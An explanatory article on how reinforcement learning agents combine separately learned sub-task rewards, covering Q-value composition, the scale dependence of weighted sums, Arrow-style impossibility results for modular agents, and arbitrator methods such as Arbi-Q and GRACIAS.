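# Combining separately learned sub-task rewards into one task

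## What does it mean to combine separately learned sub-tasks?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. Engineers use it to train robots, game players and language models. Many of their tasks have several parts. A household robot, for example, has to fetch things, keep clear of people and return to its charger before the battery dies. Teaching the parts separately is often easier than teaching the whole task, but engineers then have to combine the results so that the robot does the entire job. How they do that depends on how the parts are related and what the robot has learned for each one.

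### Rewards, values and demonstrations

Sutton and Barto set out the standard vocabulary in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. The learner is called the agent. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. At the next step, it receives a new state and a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number, and the designer uses it to tell the agent what to achieve. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

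Agents do not simply chase the next reward. They try to maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards over a whole run:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount rate γ (gamma) is usually between 0 and 1, and a reward is multiplied by γ for each step it is delayed. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 at the end of 15 steps and 0.84 at the end of 17, which gives the agent a slight reason to finish sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the total finite when a run never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

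The value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state under its policy. A Q-value gives the expected return for a state and a first action. In a made-up example, the charger gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, γ is 0.9, and the robot is two moves away. Walking straight there brings rewards of 0 and then 10, so the Q-value of the first move toward the charger is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the first move is in the wrong direction, the robot needs three more to reach the charger, so the Q-value of that move is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best possible policy can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. In *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) therefore define the solution of a task as its optimal Q-values.

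Writing a good reward function by hand is hard, and showing someone what to do is often easier. A demonstration is a recorded list of states, with the action an expert took in each. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. Ng and Russell posed the problem in 2000, and the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes one of their reasons, that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy. A reward function can also be useful in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from routes an expert drove. Copying the expert's turns doesn't help the robot at an intersection the expert never visited, but if it works out that the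 expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a sensible route from there.

Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, which matters as soon as there are two rewards to combine. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Doubling every number in a reward function also doesn't change which policy is best. Algorithms therefore use an extra rule to choose among the candidates, for instance by looking for a reward under which the expert beats every alternative by a wide margin. The learned reward is one of many that would fit the demonstrations, and its scale, meaning the size of its units, is a matter of convention.

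### A robot on a coloured grid

The running example comes from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2018). A robot moves north, south, east or west over a grid of tiles, some of them coloured. It must reach a yellow tile, where it recharges, and never touch a red tile, which is lava. Blue tiles are water, and if the robot gets wet, it must dry off on a brown tile before it goes to a yellow one. The paper treats "recharge and avoid lava" as one sub-task and the drying rule as another. The robot already has the first and must learn the second from a human operator's demonstrations.

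The drying rule is the difficult one because it depends on what the robot did earlier. Stepping onto a yellow tile from the one beside it breaks the rule if the robot has been through water and has not dried off, but it is a good move if the robot stayed dry all along. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, so if the state is just the robot's position, the reward must be the same in both cases. According to Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the rule needs two bits of memory, one for whether the robot is wet now and one for whether it has ever recharged while wet. The second bit is needed because drying off afterwards does not undo the violation.

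One could add those bits to the state, which Sutton and Barto say must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Two bits are manageable, since they multiply the number of states by at most four. But each further bit can double the number again, and someone inferring a task from demonstrations does not know beforehand which facts about the past to record. A follow-up paper, *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021), lists this need to know the relevant memory in advance as one of two shortcomings of traditional inverse reinforcement learning. The other is the lack of a principled way to compose the rewards it produces.

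The example is very small. One reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, called the problem "toy-sized" and could not tell whether the method would extend to larger ones. That is a fair complaint about the method, but the grid illustrates well how combinations go wrong, because anyone can see at a glance whether the robot has done what it should.

### Four ways for parts to make a whole

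Sometimes an agent must do both sub-tasks at the same time. A waiter crossing a dining room must keep the tray level while walking, and the grid robot must stay off the lava while heading for the charger.

Sometimes completing either sub-task is enough. Someone who needs cash can go to the bank or to a cash machine, whichever is nearer. On the grid, any yellow tile will do.

In other tasks, the parts must happen in order. Laundry, for example, has to go through the wash before the dryer. The drying rule also requires an order, but only if the robot has got wet.

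Finally, each part may have its own kind of input. A receptionist who answers French callers in French and German callers in German never needs both skills in the same call. The grid task has no parts like this, but they are common with language models. A developer may train one copy of a model on mathematics and another on programming, and want a single model that handles both kinds of question.

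A method that suits one of these cases can be wrong for another. In another made-up example, a robot reaches a junction where going left is worth 9 for task A and 2 for task B, going right is worth 2 and 9, and going straight on is worth 6 for each. If either task will do, the robot should score each direction by the larger of its two values. That gives 9, 9 and 6, so it turns left or right. If it has to serve both tasks, it can average the two values, which gives 5.5, 5.5 and 6, so it goes straight on. Using either rule in the other case would make the robot choose a worse direction.

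*Will it Blend?* (Van Niekerk et al., 2018) showed that taking the maximum of two tasks' Q-values solves "A or B" optimally, while averaging them gives only an approximation for "A and B". *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse et al., 2020) notes that even an exact solution for the averaged reward is not a true "and".

The optimality result for "or" holds for tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. Adamczyk and colleagues drop that restriction. They define a composite task by applying any function to the sub-tasks' rewards at each step, such as the maximum for "or" and the minimum for "and", and ask how closely the sub-tasks' Q-values determine those of the composite task. For "or", the larger of the sub-tasks' Q-values is never too high, but it can be too low because an agent free to collect either reward may do better by switching between them along the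 way. For "and", the smaller Q-value is never too low, but it can be too high because the best route for one sub-task may be a poor route for the other.

None of this covers sub-tasks that must be done in order. Adamczyk and colleagues explicitly consider only skills that run at the same time. Taking the smaller of two rewards at each step doesn't help a robot that must dry off first and charge later, because it never does both in the same step. In *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning*, Gigliotti, Maiorana and colleagues (2026) distinguish between combining skills at the same time ("blending") and running them in sequence ("bridging"). In blending, a decision layer gives each expert policy a weight and merges their outputs into one command, which suits walking while handling an object. In bridging, the layer selects one expert at a time, and a short connecting behaviour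 takes the robot from where the last expert left it to a state where the next can start.

Each mechanism handles cases the other can't, and they fail for different reasons. A merged command can fail in a state where each expert alone would have succeeded, especially when both drive the same joints. Switching can fail because the first skill was never required to end in a state useful to the next one. Most systems avoid this second problem by bringing the robot to rest between skills, but then a humanoid that should jump while running has to stop, jump and start running again, and it loses the momentum that would have helped the jump. The paper by Gigliotti and colleagues is mainly a position paper. They have a working system for their blended example, a humanoid that walks up to a ball and kicks it, but report no measurements yet.

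*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) provides firmer evidence on sequences, using data-structure tasks where a program can check every answer exactly. One set of language models trained only on single operations, and another trained only on tasks that chain several operations, for the same number of training steps. Training on single operations often made models better at those operations, but the gain did not reliably carry over to the chained tasks.

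### What gets combined

The most obvious things to combine are the rewards. The designer multiplies each sub-task's reward function by a fixed weight, or sometimes leaves it unweighted, adds them up, and trains a new policy on the sum. This reuses what the designer knows about the sub-tasks but none of the skill the agent acquired on them.

Value functions are combined after training. If the agent has already learned each sub-task, one can merge the Q-values and let it act on the result with no further training. However, each Q-value is calculated as if the agent will pursue only that sub-task from the next step on. The Q-value for "reach the charger" is accurate only if the robot then does whatever is best for reaching the charger, including wading through water if that is shorter. This may no longer be true once a second task also influences the robot's choices.

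A third option is to combine yes-or-no conditions on whole runs. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call such a condition a specification and define it as the set of runs that satisfy it. "A and B" is then the overlap of two sets and "A or B" is their union, with no units to reconcile. A planner or a learning algorithm still has to find behaviour that satisfies the specification. The reviewer who complained about the toy problem doubted that yes-or-no conditions could express a goal like running as fast as possible. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reply that one can often recast such goals, and give the example of a race in which every moment carries some chance of losing. An agent whose only condition is "win the race" will then run as fast as it can.

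Lastly, one can combine the trained models themselves, either by merging their outputs, as the blending robots do, or by merging the networks' parameters, as developers do with language models. This keeps more of what each part has learned than the other approaches do, but it gives the least assurance in advance about how the combination will behave.

### The problem as it stood in 2018

For the grid, a weighted sum would look like this:

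R = w₁ · R(charge) + w₂ · R(lava) + w₃ · R(dry)

The three sub-tasks don't determine the weights. Someone who learned the three rewards from separate demonstrations has three sets of numbers, each in its own units, and no way to convert between them. *Learning and Teaching Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, a poster on the same project by Ho, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, criticizes rewards for having no "common currency".

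In their 2018 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wrote that for many kinds of numerical reward, combining them "remains an ad-hoc procedure". One could take a weighted sum of the sub-task rewards on the grid, but "wildly different behaviors would result" depending on the rewards' relative scales and the discount rate. They also showed that even a single learned reward could go wrong. After one charging tile was removed, a robot maximising that reward went through the lava. They found the existing methods for composing tasks too narrow, since each handled only "or" or only "and". The guarantee for "and" only limited how far the agent would fall short of optimising both rewards, and an agent can fall slightly short and still step in lava.

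Part of this is out of date, because by 2020 Nangue Tasse and colleagues could combine value functions exactly under "and", "or" and "not" for a restricted class of goal-reaching tasks. The complaint about weighted sums holds up better. Gigliotti and colleagues still describe balancing stability, progress and safety within one reward as a problem in itself. To train their kicking robot without adding raw rewards, they sort the rewards into groups, estimate separately for each group how much better an action is than the average one, bring those estimates to a common scale, and then add them.

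## What is gained by learning the parts of a task separately?

Learning the parts of a task separately can help because the whole task can be far larger than its parts, and harder to describe, test and reuse. Engineers often train the agent on the whole task from the start instead, which avoids having to combine rewards.

### Smaller learning problems

Learning the parts of a task separately can reduce the number of states that have to be learned. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) illustrates this with a small game in which a rabbit on a 5 by 5 grid has to find food and avoid a wolf. The rabbit alone can be in 25 places. Adding the wolf gives 25 × 25 = 625 combinations of positions, and adding the food gives 25³ = 15,625. An agent that learns the whole game with a table of Q-values needs an entry for every action in each of those states. If one module,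 a learner with its own reward, learns to find food and another learns to avoid the wolf, each can ignore the object that doesn't concern it and so has 625 states. Together they have 1,250 states, which is 8% of the number for the whole game.

The gap in the number of states widens quickly as objects are added. With five objects besides the rabbit, the joint problem has 25⁶ states, about 244 million, while five modules with one object each have 3,125 in total.

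Some of this saving can disappear when the modules have to act together. Simpkins and Isbell train another learner to decide which module controls the rabbit at each step. If that learner's state has to include the whole grid, there are again 15,625 states. Its table is still half the size of the one for learning everything at once, because it chooses between two modules instead of four moves.

Modules can also help neural networks, which don't need a table because they can estimate values for states that were not in their training. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) used another grid world to compare a single network with an agent that had one learner for each bodily need. The modular agent learned faster and coped better with changes to its surroundings. The paper suggests that modules make an agent explore, because while it acts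 on one need, the learners for the other needs get experience of places they would not have led it to.

The same arithmetic applies when a language model writes a program. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to split a problem into functions and then write several versions of each one. With six functions and eight versions of each, the 48 pieces of code can be combined into 8⁶ = 262,144 programs, which ordinary processors can test cheaply. However, the model writes each function without seeing the code of the others, so any one program is less likely to work. On a set of programming problems, splitting helped only when there was a large budget for searching through the combinations. With 5,000 tokens of text per problem, a small model using this method solved 18%, against 29% for the same model trained in a standard way to write whole programs. With 100,000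 tokens, it solved 44%, against 40% for the standard model.

### Designing one reward at a time

People also find it easier to say what they want in one situation than in several. A designer who tunes a single reward function for many environments often corrects the robot's behaviour in one and breaks it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method that lets the designer write a separate reward function for each environment and then infers a common one from them. The method divides the problem by environment, not by sub-task. It assumes that there is one true reward, which the designer knows intuitively but can't easily write down.

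Each designed reward counts as evidence about that true reward. The assumption is that whatever the designer settled on for an environment makes the robot behave well there, as judged by the true reward. To assess a candidate θ for the true reward, the method works out the path the robot would take in environment Mᵢ under the designed reward θ̃ᵢ. It then scores that path using the candidate:

P(θ̃ᵢ | θ, Mᵢ) ∝ exp(β · R(pathᵢ; θ))

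The number β measures the designer's reliability. The candidate becomes more probable if the path scores well compared with the paths other rewards would have produced in the same environment. The method multiplies these probabilities across all the environments, and by the candidate's starting probability. The robot then plans with the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities.

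Suppose one environment contains sand and rock. The designer gives sand a reward of −1 and rock −5, and the robot keeps to the sand. In a second environment, with rock and mud, the designer gives rock −1 and mud −3, and the robot keeps to the rock. The two rewards for rock differ, but a candidate reward that is highest for sand and lowest for mud gives both paths a high score. The mismatched units do no harm here because only the paths count. But this works only because all the designed rewards stand for the same goal. A reward for recharging and a reward for drying off stand for different goals, so neither is evidence about how much the other should count.

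Ratner and colleagues tested the method on people recruited online. In the first study, 30 participants used sliders to set rewards for the terrain in five grid worlds. In the second, 60 participants set four weights for a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Participants designed rewards both separately for each environment and jointly for all of them. Across the two domains, separate design took 51.4% less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. In new environments, the resulting rewards led to 69.8% less regret, the amount by which the robot's path falls short of the best path under the true reward.

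Ratner and colleagues tested whether the better solutions came from the inference rather than from dividing up the work. They applied the same kind of inference to the jointly designed rewards. This reduced regret, but separate design still did better.

The advantage of separate design shrank when the environments did not divide the problem well. In follow-up experiments with five types of terrain, separate design did best when each environment contained three or four of them. The two methods performed about equally when each environment contained all five, because the designer still had to weigh everything at once, and when each contained only two, because the trade-offs were simple with either method. Separate design saved a significant amount of time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although it still had lower regret and was easier to use. The gain in quality was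 also smaller, and no longer significant, when only a narrow range of rewards would produce the right path in each environment, because each environment was then hard on its own. Participants in all of these studies could see the path they were supposed to produce, whereas a real designer has to decide on it first.

### Parts that can be reused and checked

A programmer who has written a food-finding module might want to add a wolf-avoiding module written by someone else, much as programmers use each other's software libraries. Simpkins and Isbell want to make this possible. They point out that earlier research teams wrote all their modules together and gave them rewards on comparable scales, which programmers working separately can't be expected to do.

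Skills can be reused in the same way. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks* (2025) trained one policy to reach a red goal and another to reach a blue one. It then froze both and used a new task, "go to the red goal, then the blue goal", to train only the mechanism that combines them. The agent learned the new task. Training everything together gave similar results and produced the same two skills. Combining skills with "and", "or" and "not" can make a small number of them cover many more tasks.

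A part with its own goal can also have its own test. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine such tests into a guarantee for the whole task. In its example, an agent crosses a labyrinth without touching lava, and each sub-task is to cross one room. Every sub-task has a set of states where it may begin, a set where it must end, a time limit and a required probability of success. Wherever one sub-task ends, the next must be able to begin. If the policy for each sub-task reaches its required probability from every starting state, the probability of completing the whole task is at least the value calculated from those required probabilities. For three rooms in a row at 0.98 each, that is 0.98³, or about 0.94. An engineer who needs a guarantee of 0.95 then knows that the policy for at least one room needs more training.

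Neary and colleagues also reused trained policies in a new environment and correctly predicted, without the agent taking any steps there, that the combination would meet its specification. In practice, the guarantee depends on estimates from trial runs, because engineers can rarely test a policy from every starting state.

Testing the parts separately also helps to find faults. If a robot making popcorn can't open the microwave, a test of the whole task doesn't show whether it could have put the bag inside. *ManiUnit* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore restores a simulated household to the moment before each operation and tests that operation on its own. When the operation is throwing away a can, the robot passes if the can is in the bin and the robot has let go of it.

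### When the parts depend on each other

For a four-legged robot with an arm on its back, learning to walk and reach separately can limit how much space the arm can reach, even though the two seem like natural parts of the task. *Deep Whole-Body Control* (Fu, Cheng and Pathak, 2022) compared separate policies for the legs and the arm with a single policy for both. In simulation, the arm could reach 0.82 cubic metres of space under the single policy and only 0.58 under separate ones, because the single policy learned to bend and stretch the legs to help the arm. A leg policy trained only to walk is not rewarded for crouching so that the arm can reach something on the floor.

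Fu and colleagues also tried a version in which one network observed the whole body, but the arm learned only from the reaching reward and the legs only from the walking reward. This version achieved 0.65 cubic metres, so most of the improvement came from training each limb on the other's reward as well as its own. But at first each limb learned only from its own reward, and they phased in the other gradually, because a robot that trains on both from the beginning tends to become good at only one task.

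Adding separately learned Q-values can also leave an agent standing still, as Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) show in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose two goals are each worth 1, either is one step away, and reaching one ends the run. Going to a goal is worth 1 to one module and 0 to the other, for a total of 1. With a discount rate of 0.9, waiting a step is worth 0.9 to each module, because each module's value assumes the agent will go to that module's goal next. The total for waiting is 1.8, so the agent waits and faces the same choice at the next step.

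Letting one module decide at a time avoids this, but then the agent can only take actions that some module would choose. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge that the best action may not be among those. In the earlier example, going straight on at the junction served both tasks best, but a robot pursuing either task alone would not have gone that way.

### Recent comparisons with joint training

For language models, practice on the whole task has proved hard to replace. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* reports that models trained on chains of operations generally kept or improved their ability at single operations, but training on single operations did not reliably improve performance on chains. The difference was greatest in tasks where the model has to merge the results of separate branches. All the models were nearly perfect at the single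 steps, but those trained only on single steps soon dropped to almost zero as the composed tasks grew longer. One reason is that errors add up. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a chain of 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. The model also has to learn to carry the result of one step into the next.

Even a little practice at combining skills may help a model a lot. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of mathematical problems brought no improvement when the model's earlier training had contained only single problems, but it did help when that training had included chains of two. The paper notes a different result from an earlier study, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had, so the question remains unsettled.

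Parts of a task can be trained jointly without sharing a single model. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) compared ways to train a pipeline of agents. Giving each agent its own policy worked better than sharing one, but training all the agents together worked better than training them one at a time. When the parts have separate inputs, as with mathematics and programming, the choice between joint and separate training may mainly affect computing time. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that mixed training roughly matched the results of separate training followed by merging, and took 58.3% as much computing time.

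Separate learning did better in the robot experiments. Wei and colleagues cut recordings of complete household tasks into single operations, each with its own instruction. On two tasks, a policy trained on the pieces succeeded at 78.7% of individual operations, compared with 49.3% for one trained on the complete recordings. One likely reason is that a closed microwave looks the same before and after the food goes in, so a robot instructed only to make popcorn has to work out whether to open the door or press start. The policy trained on pieces receives an instruction that specifies which to do.

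The whole-task policy alone succeeded 4% of the time on complete tasks. Adding a planner that handed some operations to the other policy raised this to 18%, but the robot still failed most of the time. The transitions between operations are one weak point. Across the full set of operations, success fell by about 56% in relative terms when the robot's joints started in a different position from the one in the recordings.

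How much the joins matter also depends on the type of policy. *Implicit Behavior Coordination from Sub-Task Demonstrations by Exploiting Overlap-Induced Multimodality* (2026) reports that one type collapsed when trained only on separate recordings of moving, picking up and placing, because it relied on complete recordings to learn when to switch behaviours. Two other types could use the separate recordings, most of which fitted together well.

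*PILOT* (2026) describes a trade-off for humanoid robots. Separate controllers for the upper and lower body are efficient to train but can work against each other, while a single controller has objectives that interfere with one another during training. *BAT* (Baek, Kim and Ha, 2026) keeps both kinds and switches between them. The separate controllers generally followed arm movements more accurately, and the single one was better with the legs and steadier when running. With switching, the robot completed 85.2% of long sequences built from familiar combinations of movements, and 71.3% when the movements were new.

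## Why does a weighted sum depend on the scale of each reward?

Anyone who adds two rewards has to decide how much a unit of one is worth in units of the other. In this made-up example, two modules assign values to three actions:

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Module 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 1.0 | **1.2** | 1.0 |
| Sum with module 2 multiplied by ten | 1.0 | 6.6 | **10.0** |
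| Sum with module 1 multiplied by ten | **10.0** | 6.6 | 1.0 |

The second action has the highest plain sum and is a fair compromise. If the programmer of module 2 had used units a tenth of the size, its values would be ten times larger and the third action would have the highest sum. Multiplying module 1's values by ten instead would give the first action the highest sum. Neither change would affect how an agent acts when running either module alone.

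A much smaller rescaling is enough to change the result. If we multiply module 2's rewards by k, the three totals are 1, 0.6 + 0.6k and k, so the compromise wins only while k is between 2/3 and 1.5.

Choosing weights doesn't remove the dependence on scale, because a weight and a scale both just multiply the reward. A weight of 0.5 on a reward in cents has the same effect as a weight of 50 on that reward in dollars. "Both tasks count equally" therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the units. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends Harsanyi's theorem, a classic argument for weighted sums, to reinforcement learning, but the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

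Scale matters even when the weights have a meaning of their own, such as probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right and weights each theory's scores by the probability that the theory is correct. If one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets far more influence than its probability warrants. The paper suggests summing scores only across theories with comparable units and handling the rest in some other way.

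### Learned rewards have no natural units

A designer who writes both rewards can try to keep their units alike, but rewards inferred from demonstrations have no units to match. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which differences between reward functions can't be learned from various kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts.

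The simplest such difference is positive scaling, such as doubling every reward. Another is potential-based shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for moving from s to s′:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A robot might get a little extra reward for moving toward its charger and lose it again for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are best, because the potential added at one step is subtracted at the next. Over a whole run, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state, and the agent's actions can't change it.

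Shaping terms in one sub-task's reward also cancel in the sum, provided they use the same discount rate as the combined task. But if one reward is ten times too large, that error does not cancel. Skalse and colleagues' general test is whether all the rewards that fit the data give the same result in the intended application. Rewards that differ only in scale give the same result when planning a single sub-task, but they can give different results when two sub-tasks' rewards are added.

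Demonstrations also don't show how good the second-best action is. If an expert always takes the first of three actions, that choice is consistent with values of 1.0, 0.6 and 0, but also with 1.0, 0.1 and 0. If each module in the opening example assigns only 0.1 to the second action, the totals become 1.0, 0.2 and 1.0, and the compromise comes last. Rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1 would not distinguish these cases, because the values in both already do.

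An expert who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who always acts optimally, but still doesn't reveal its scale. A common model, which Skalse and colleagues include in their analysis, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β · A), where A measures how the action compares with the best one and β is the expert's reliability. If one of two actions is better by 1 and β is 2, the expert takes it 88% of the time. The percentage is the same if the action is better by 10 and β is 0.2. We could compare the scales by assuming that the people who demonstrated charging and lava avoidance were equally reliable, but then a clumsy demonstrator who cared a lot about the lava would look like a skilled one who cared little.

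### Five conditions that no rule can meet together

Perhaps some rule other than addition could combine the modules without depending on their units. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, showed that any such rule has to give up something else. They treated the agent as a small society whose modules vote on the next action, and asked for a voting rule that meets five conditions:

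- **Universality:** the rule works for any set of modules.
- **Unanimity:** if every module prefers the same action, the rule picks it.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the choice between actions A and B does not depend on whether some other action C is available.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all of one module's Q-values by a positive number does not change the choice.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no module gets its way every time.

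With three or more actions, no rule meets all five conditions. The argument relies on Arrow's theorem about voting. As *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) states it, with at least three options, any rule that respects unanimous preferences, ignores irrelevant alternatives and ranks the options consistently must leave every decision to one voter.

Voters in Arrow's theorem only rank the options. Modules supply numbers, but the numbers don't help if each module's units and zero point are arbitrary. When the rule compares just two actions, a change of units can turn a gap of 0.4 into one of 4 or 400, so the only reliable information is which action each module scores higher. Majority votes based on rankings alone can form a cycle. Suppose three modules rank the actions A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so every action loses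 to another by a majority.

The action a weighted sum selects depends on the scale of each module's values. Multiplying the values instead removes this dependence, but makes the choice depend on where each module's zero is. In the opening example, the products are 0, 0.36 and 0, so the second action wins at any scale. If module 2's values are all 10 higher, the products are 10, 6.36 and 0, and the first action wins. Demonstrations don't determine the zero point either, because potential-based shaping shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount.

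Another idea is to rescale each module's values to run from 0 to 1. This makes the units irrelevant but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the agent gains a fourth action worth 0 to module 1 and −9 to module 2. The action is bad for both modules, but it widens module 2's range, so module 2's rescaled values for the original three actions become 0.9, 0.96 and 1. The totals are now 1.9, 1.56 and 1, and the agent takes the first action instead of the compromise.

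We can also give up universality by restricting the preferences that modules may have. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, discusses "single-peaked" preferences, where the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. If three modules have single-peaked preferences over a robot's speed, a majority will prefer the middle of their three favourite speeds to any other speed. This restriction suits a choice of speed better than a choice between fetching a cup and opening a door.

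Hardly anyone would want to give up unanimity, because that would mean passing over an action that every module prefers. That leaves non-dictatorship as the condition to give up. Bhat and colleagues proposed a "benevolent dictator", a special module that chooses the action for the whole agent, but they didn't specify how it should choose.

The theorem shows that no rule works for every possible set of modules, but two particular modules may still combine well. One of its conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is also easier to give up here than in an election. Simpkins and Isbell defend it partly because it stops a module from gaining influence by misreporting its preferences, which a module with fixed Q-values cannot do anyway. Without the condition, though, a useless fourth action can still change the outcome.

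### The rabbit and the wolf

Simpkins and Isbell implemented the benevolent dictator as an algorithm and tested it in their rabbit game. The food module receives 1 when the rabbit eats and −0.1 at every other step. The wolf module receives −1 when the wolf catches the rabbit and 0.1 for each step the rabbit stays safe. The game never ends, because new food appears after each meal and a caught rabbit restarts somewhere else. Simpkins and Isbell compared agents using a separate score, which gives 1 for a step with a meal, 0 for being caught and 0.5 for any other step.

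Simpkins and Isbell compared their algorithm with an agent that, at each step, adds its modules' Q-values for each move and makes the move with the highest total. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* also describes this design. They first trained this agent with rewards on similar scales. They then multiplied the wolf module's reward by ten, as if another programmer had written it, and trained the agent again. Its score levelled off significantly lower.

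Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, works through a case where the food module's reward is inflated. The wolf stands between the rabbit and the food, adjacent to both. A safe step is worth 0.5 to the wolf module, and γ is 0.9. The food module ignores the wolf, so its Q-value for moving right, toward the food, is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. For moving left it is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62. (The dissertation prints 0.72, an error that doesn't affect the outcome.) The wolf module's values are −0.4 for right and 0.95 for left. The totals are 0.4 for right and 1.57 for left, so the rabbit moves left and escapes. If the food module's values are multiplied by ten, the totals become 7.6 and 7.15, and the rabbit walks into the wolf. Any multiplier above 7.5 has the same result.

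In Simpkins and Isbell's alternative, Arbi-Q, the extra learner that decides which module controls the rabbit is called the arbitrator, and its reward is the score. When the wolf is next to the rabbit in Simpkins's example, letting the food module choose is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, and letting the wolf module choose is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The modules' Q-values don't appear in this calculation, so multiplying them by ten doesn't change the result. In the experiment, Arbi-Q scored similarly to the additive agent with matched rewards, and continued to do so when the wolf module's reward was multiplied by ten.

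The comparison is a little unfair to the additive agent, because Arbi-Q trained on the score Simpkins and Isbell used to judge it, while the additive agent never received that score. The experiment clearly shows that adding Q-values is sensitive to scale, but not that Arbi-Q would beat an additive agent with weights tuned to raise the score.

### Someone still has to state the trade-off

Arbi-Q takes the trade-off between food and danger from the score rather than learning it. A meal scores 0.5 more than an uneventful step and being caught scores 0.5 less, so one meal and one death together score the same as two uneventful steps. A designer who finds that absurd has to change the numbers, and the arbitrator will then learn to choose differently among the modules.

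Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge that the arbitrator's reward encodes the trade-offs between modules, and that food may matter more to some rabbits than to others. They consider this extra reward a small burden, although they admit that it is not obvious how to write one. They suggest asking why the agent has its sub-goals (the rabbit eats and hides to live longer) or thinking of the overall reward as the score in a video game.

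Setting the trade-off in one place and in one set of units lets a programmer replace the wolf module without revising anything else, whereas a weighted sum may need new weights every time a module changes. But setting it is easy in the rabbit game mainly because a game comes with a natural score. The designer of a household robot would have to decide how long a delay in charging is as bad as a scratch on the furniture, and choosing weights would have raised the same question.

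*Auction-Based Scheduling* (Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan, 2024) gives each objective its own policy and has the policies bid at every step for the right to choose the next action. Programmers can create and replace the policies independently, as Simpkins and Isbell wanted. But the policies bid from budgets fixed in advance, and a policy with a larger budget can outbid the others more often, so whoever divides up the budget also sets a trade-off between the objectives. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, Shabadi and Mallik (2026) extend the idea to objectives that appear and disappear while the agent is running. They assume that all the objectives are of one kind, such as reaching various places, so they avoid having to weigh very different kinds of goals against each other.

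### Weights that change with the situation

Because Arbi-Q can take only actions that some module would choose, it loses the compromise in the opening example. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bring it back by letting the arbitrator learn weights. Their method, GRACIAS, uses neural networks for both the modules and the arbitrator. In each state s, the arbitrator gives every module i a weight between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the action a with the highest weighted total:

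Q(s, a) = w₁(s) · Q₁(s, a) + w₂(s) · Q₂(s, a) + …

If someone has multiplied module 2's reward by ten, the arbitrator can learn weights of 1 and 0.1, which bring the totals back to 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. It learns these weights from a reward for the whole task, so Gupta and colleagues have to specify the trade-off, as Simpkins and Isbell do.

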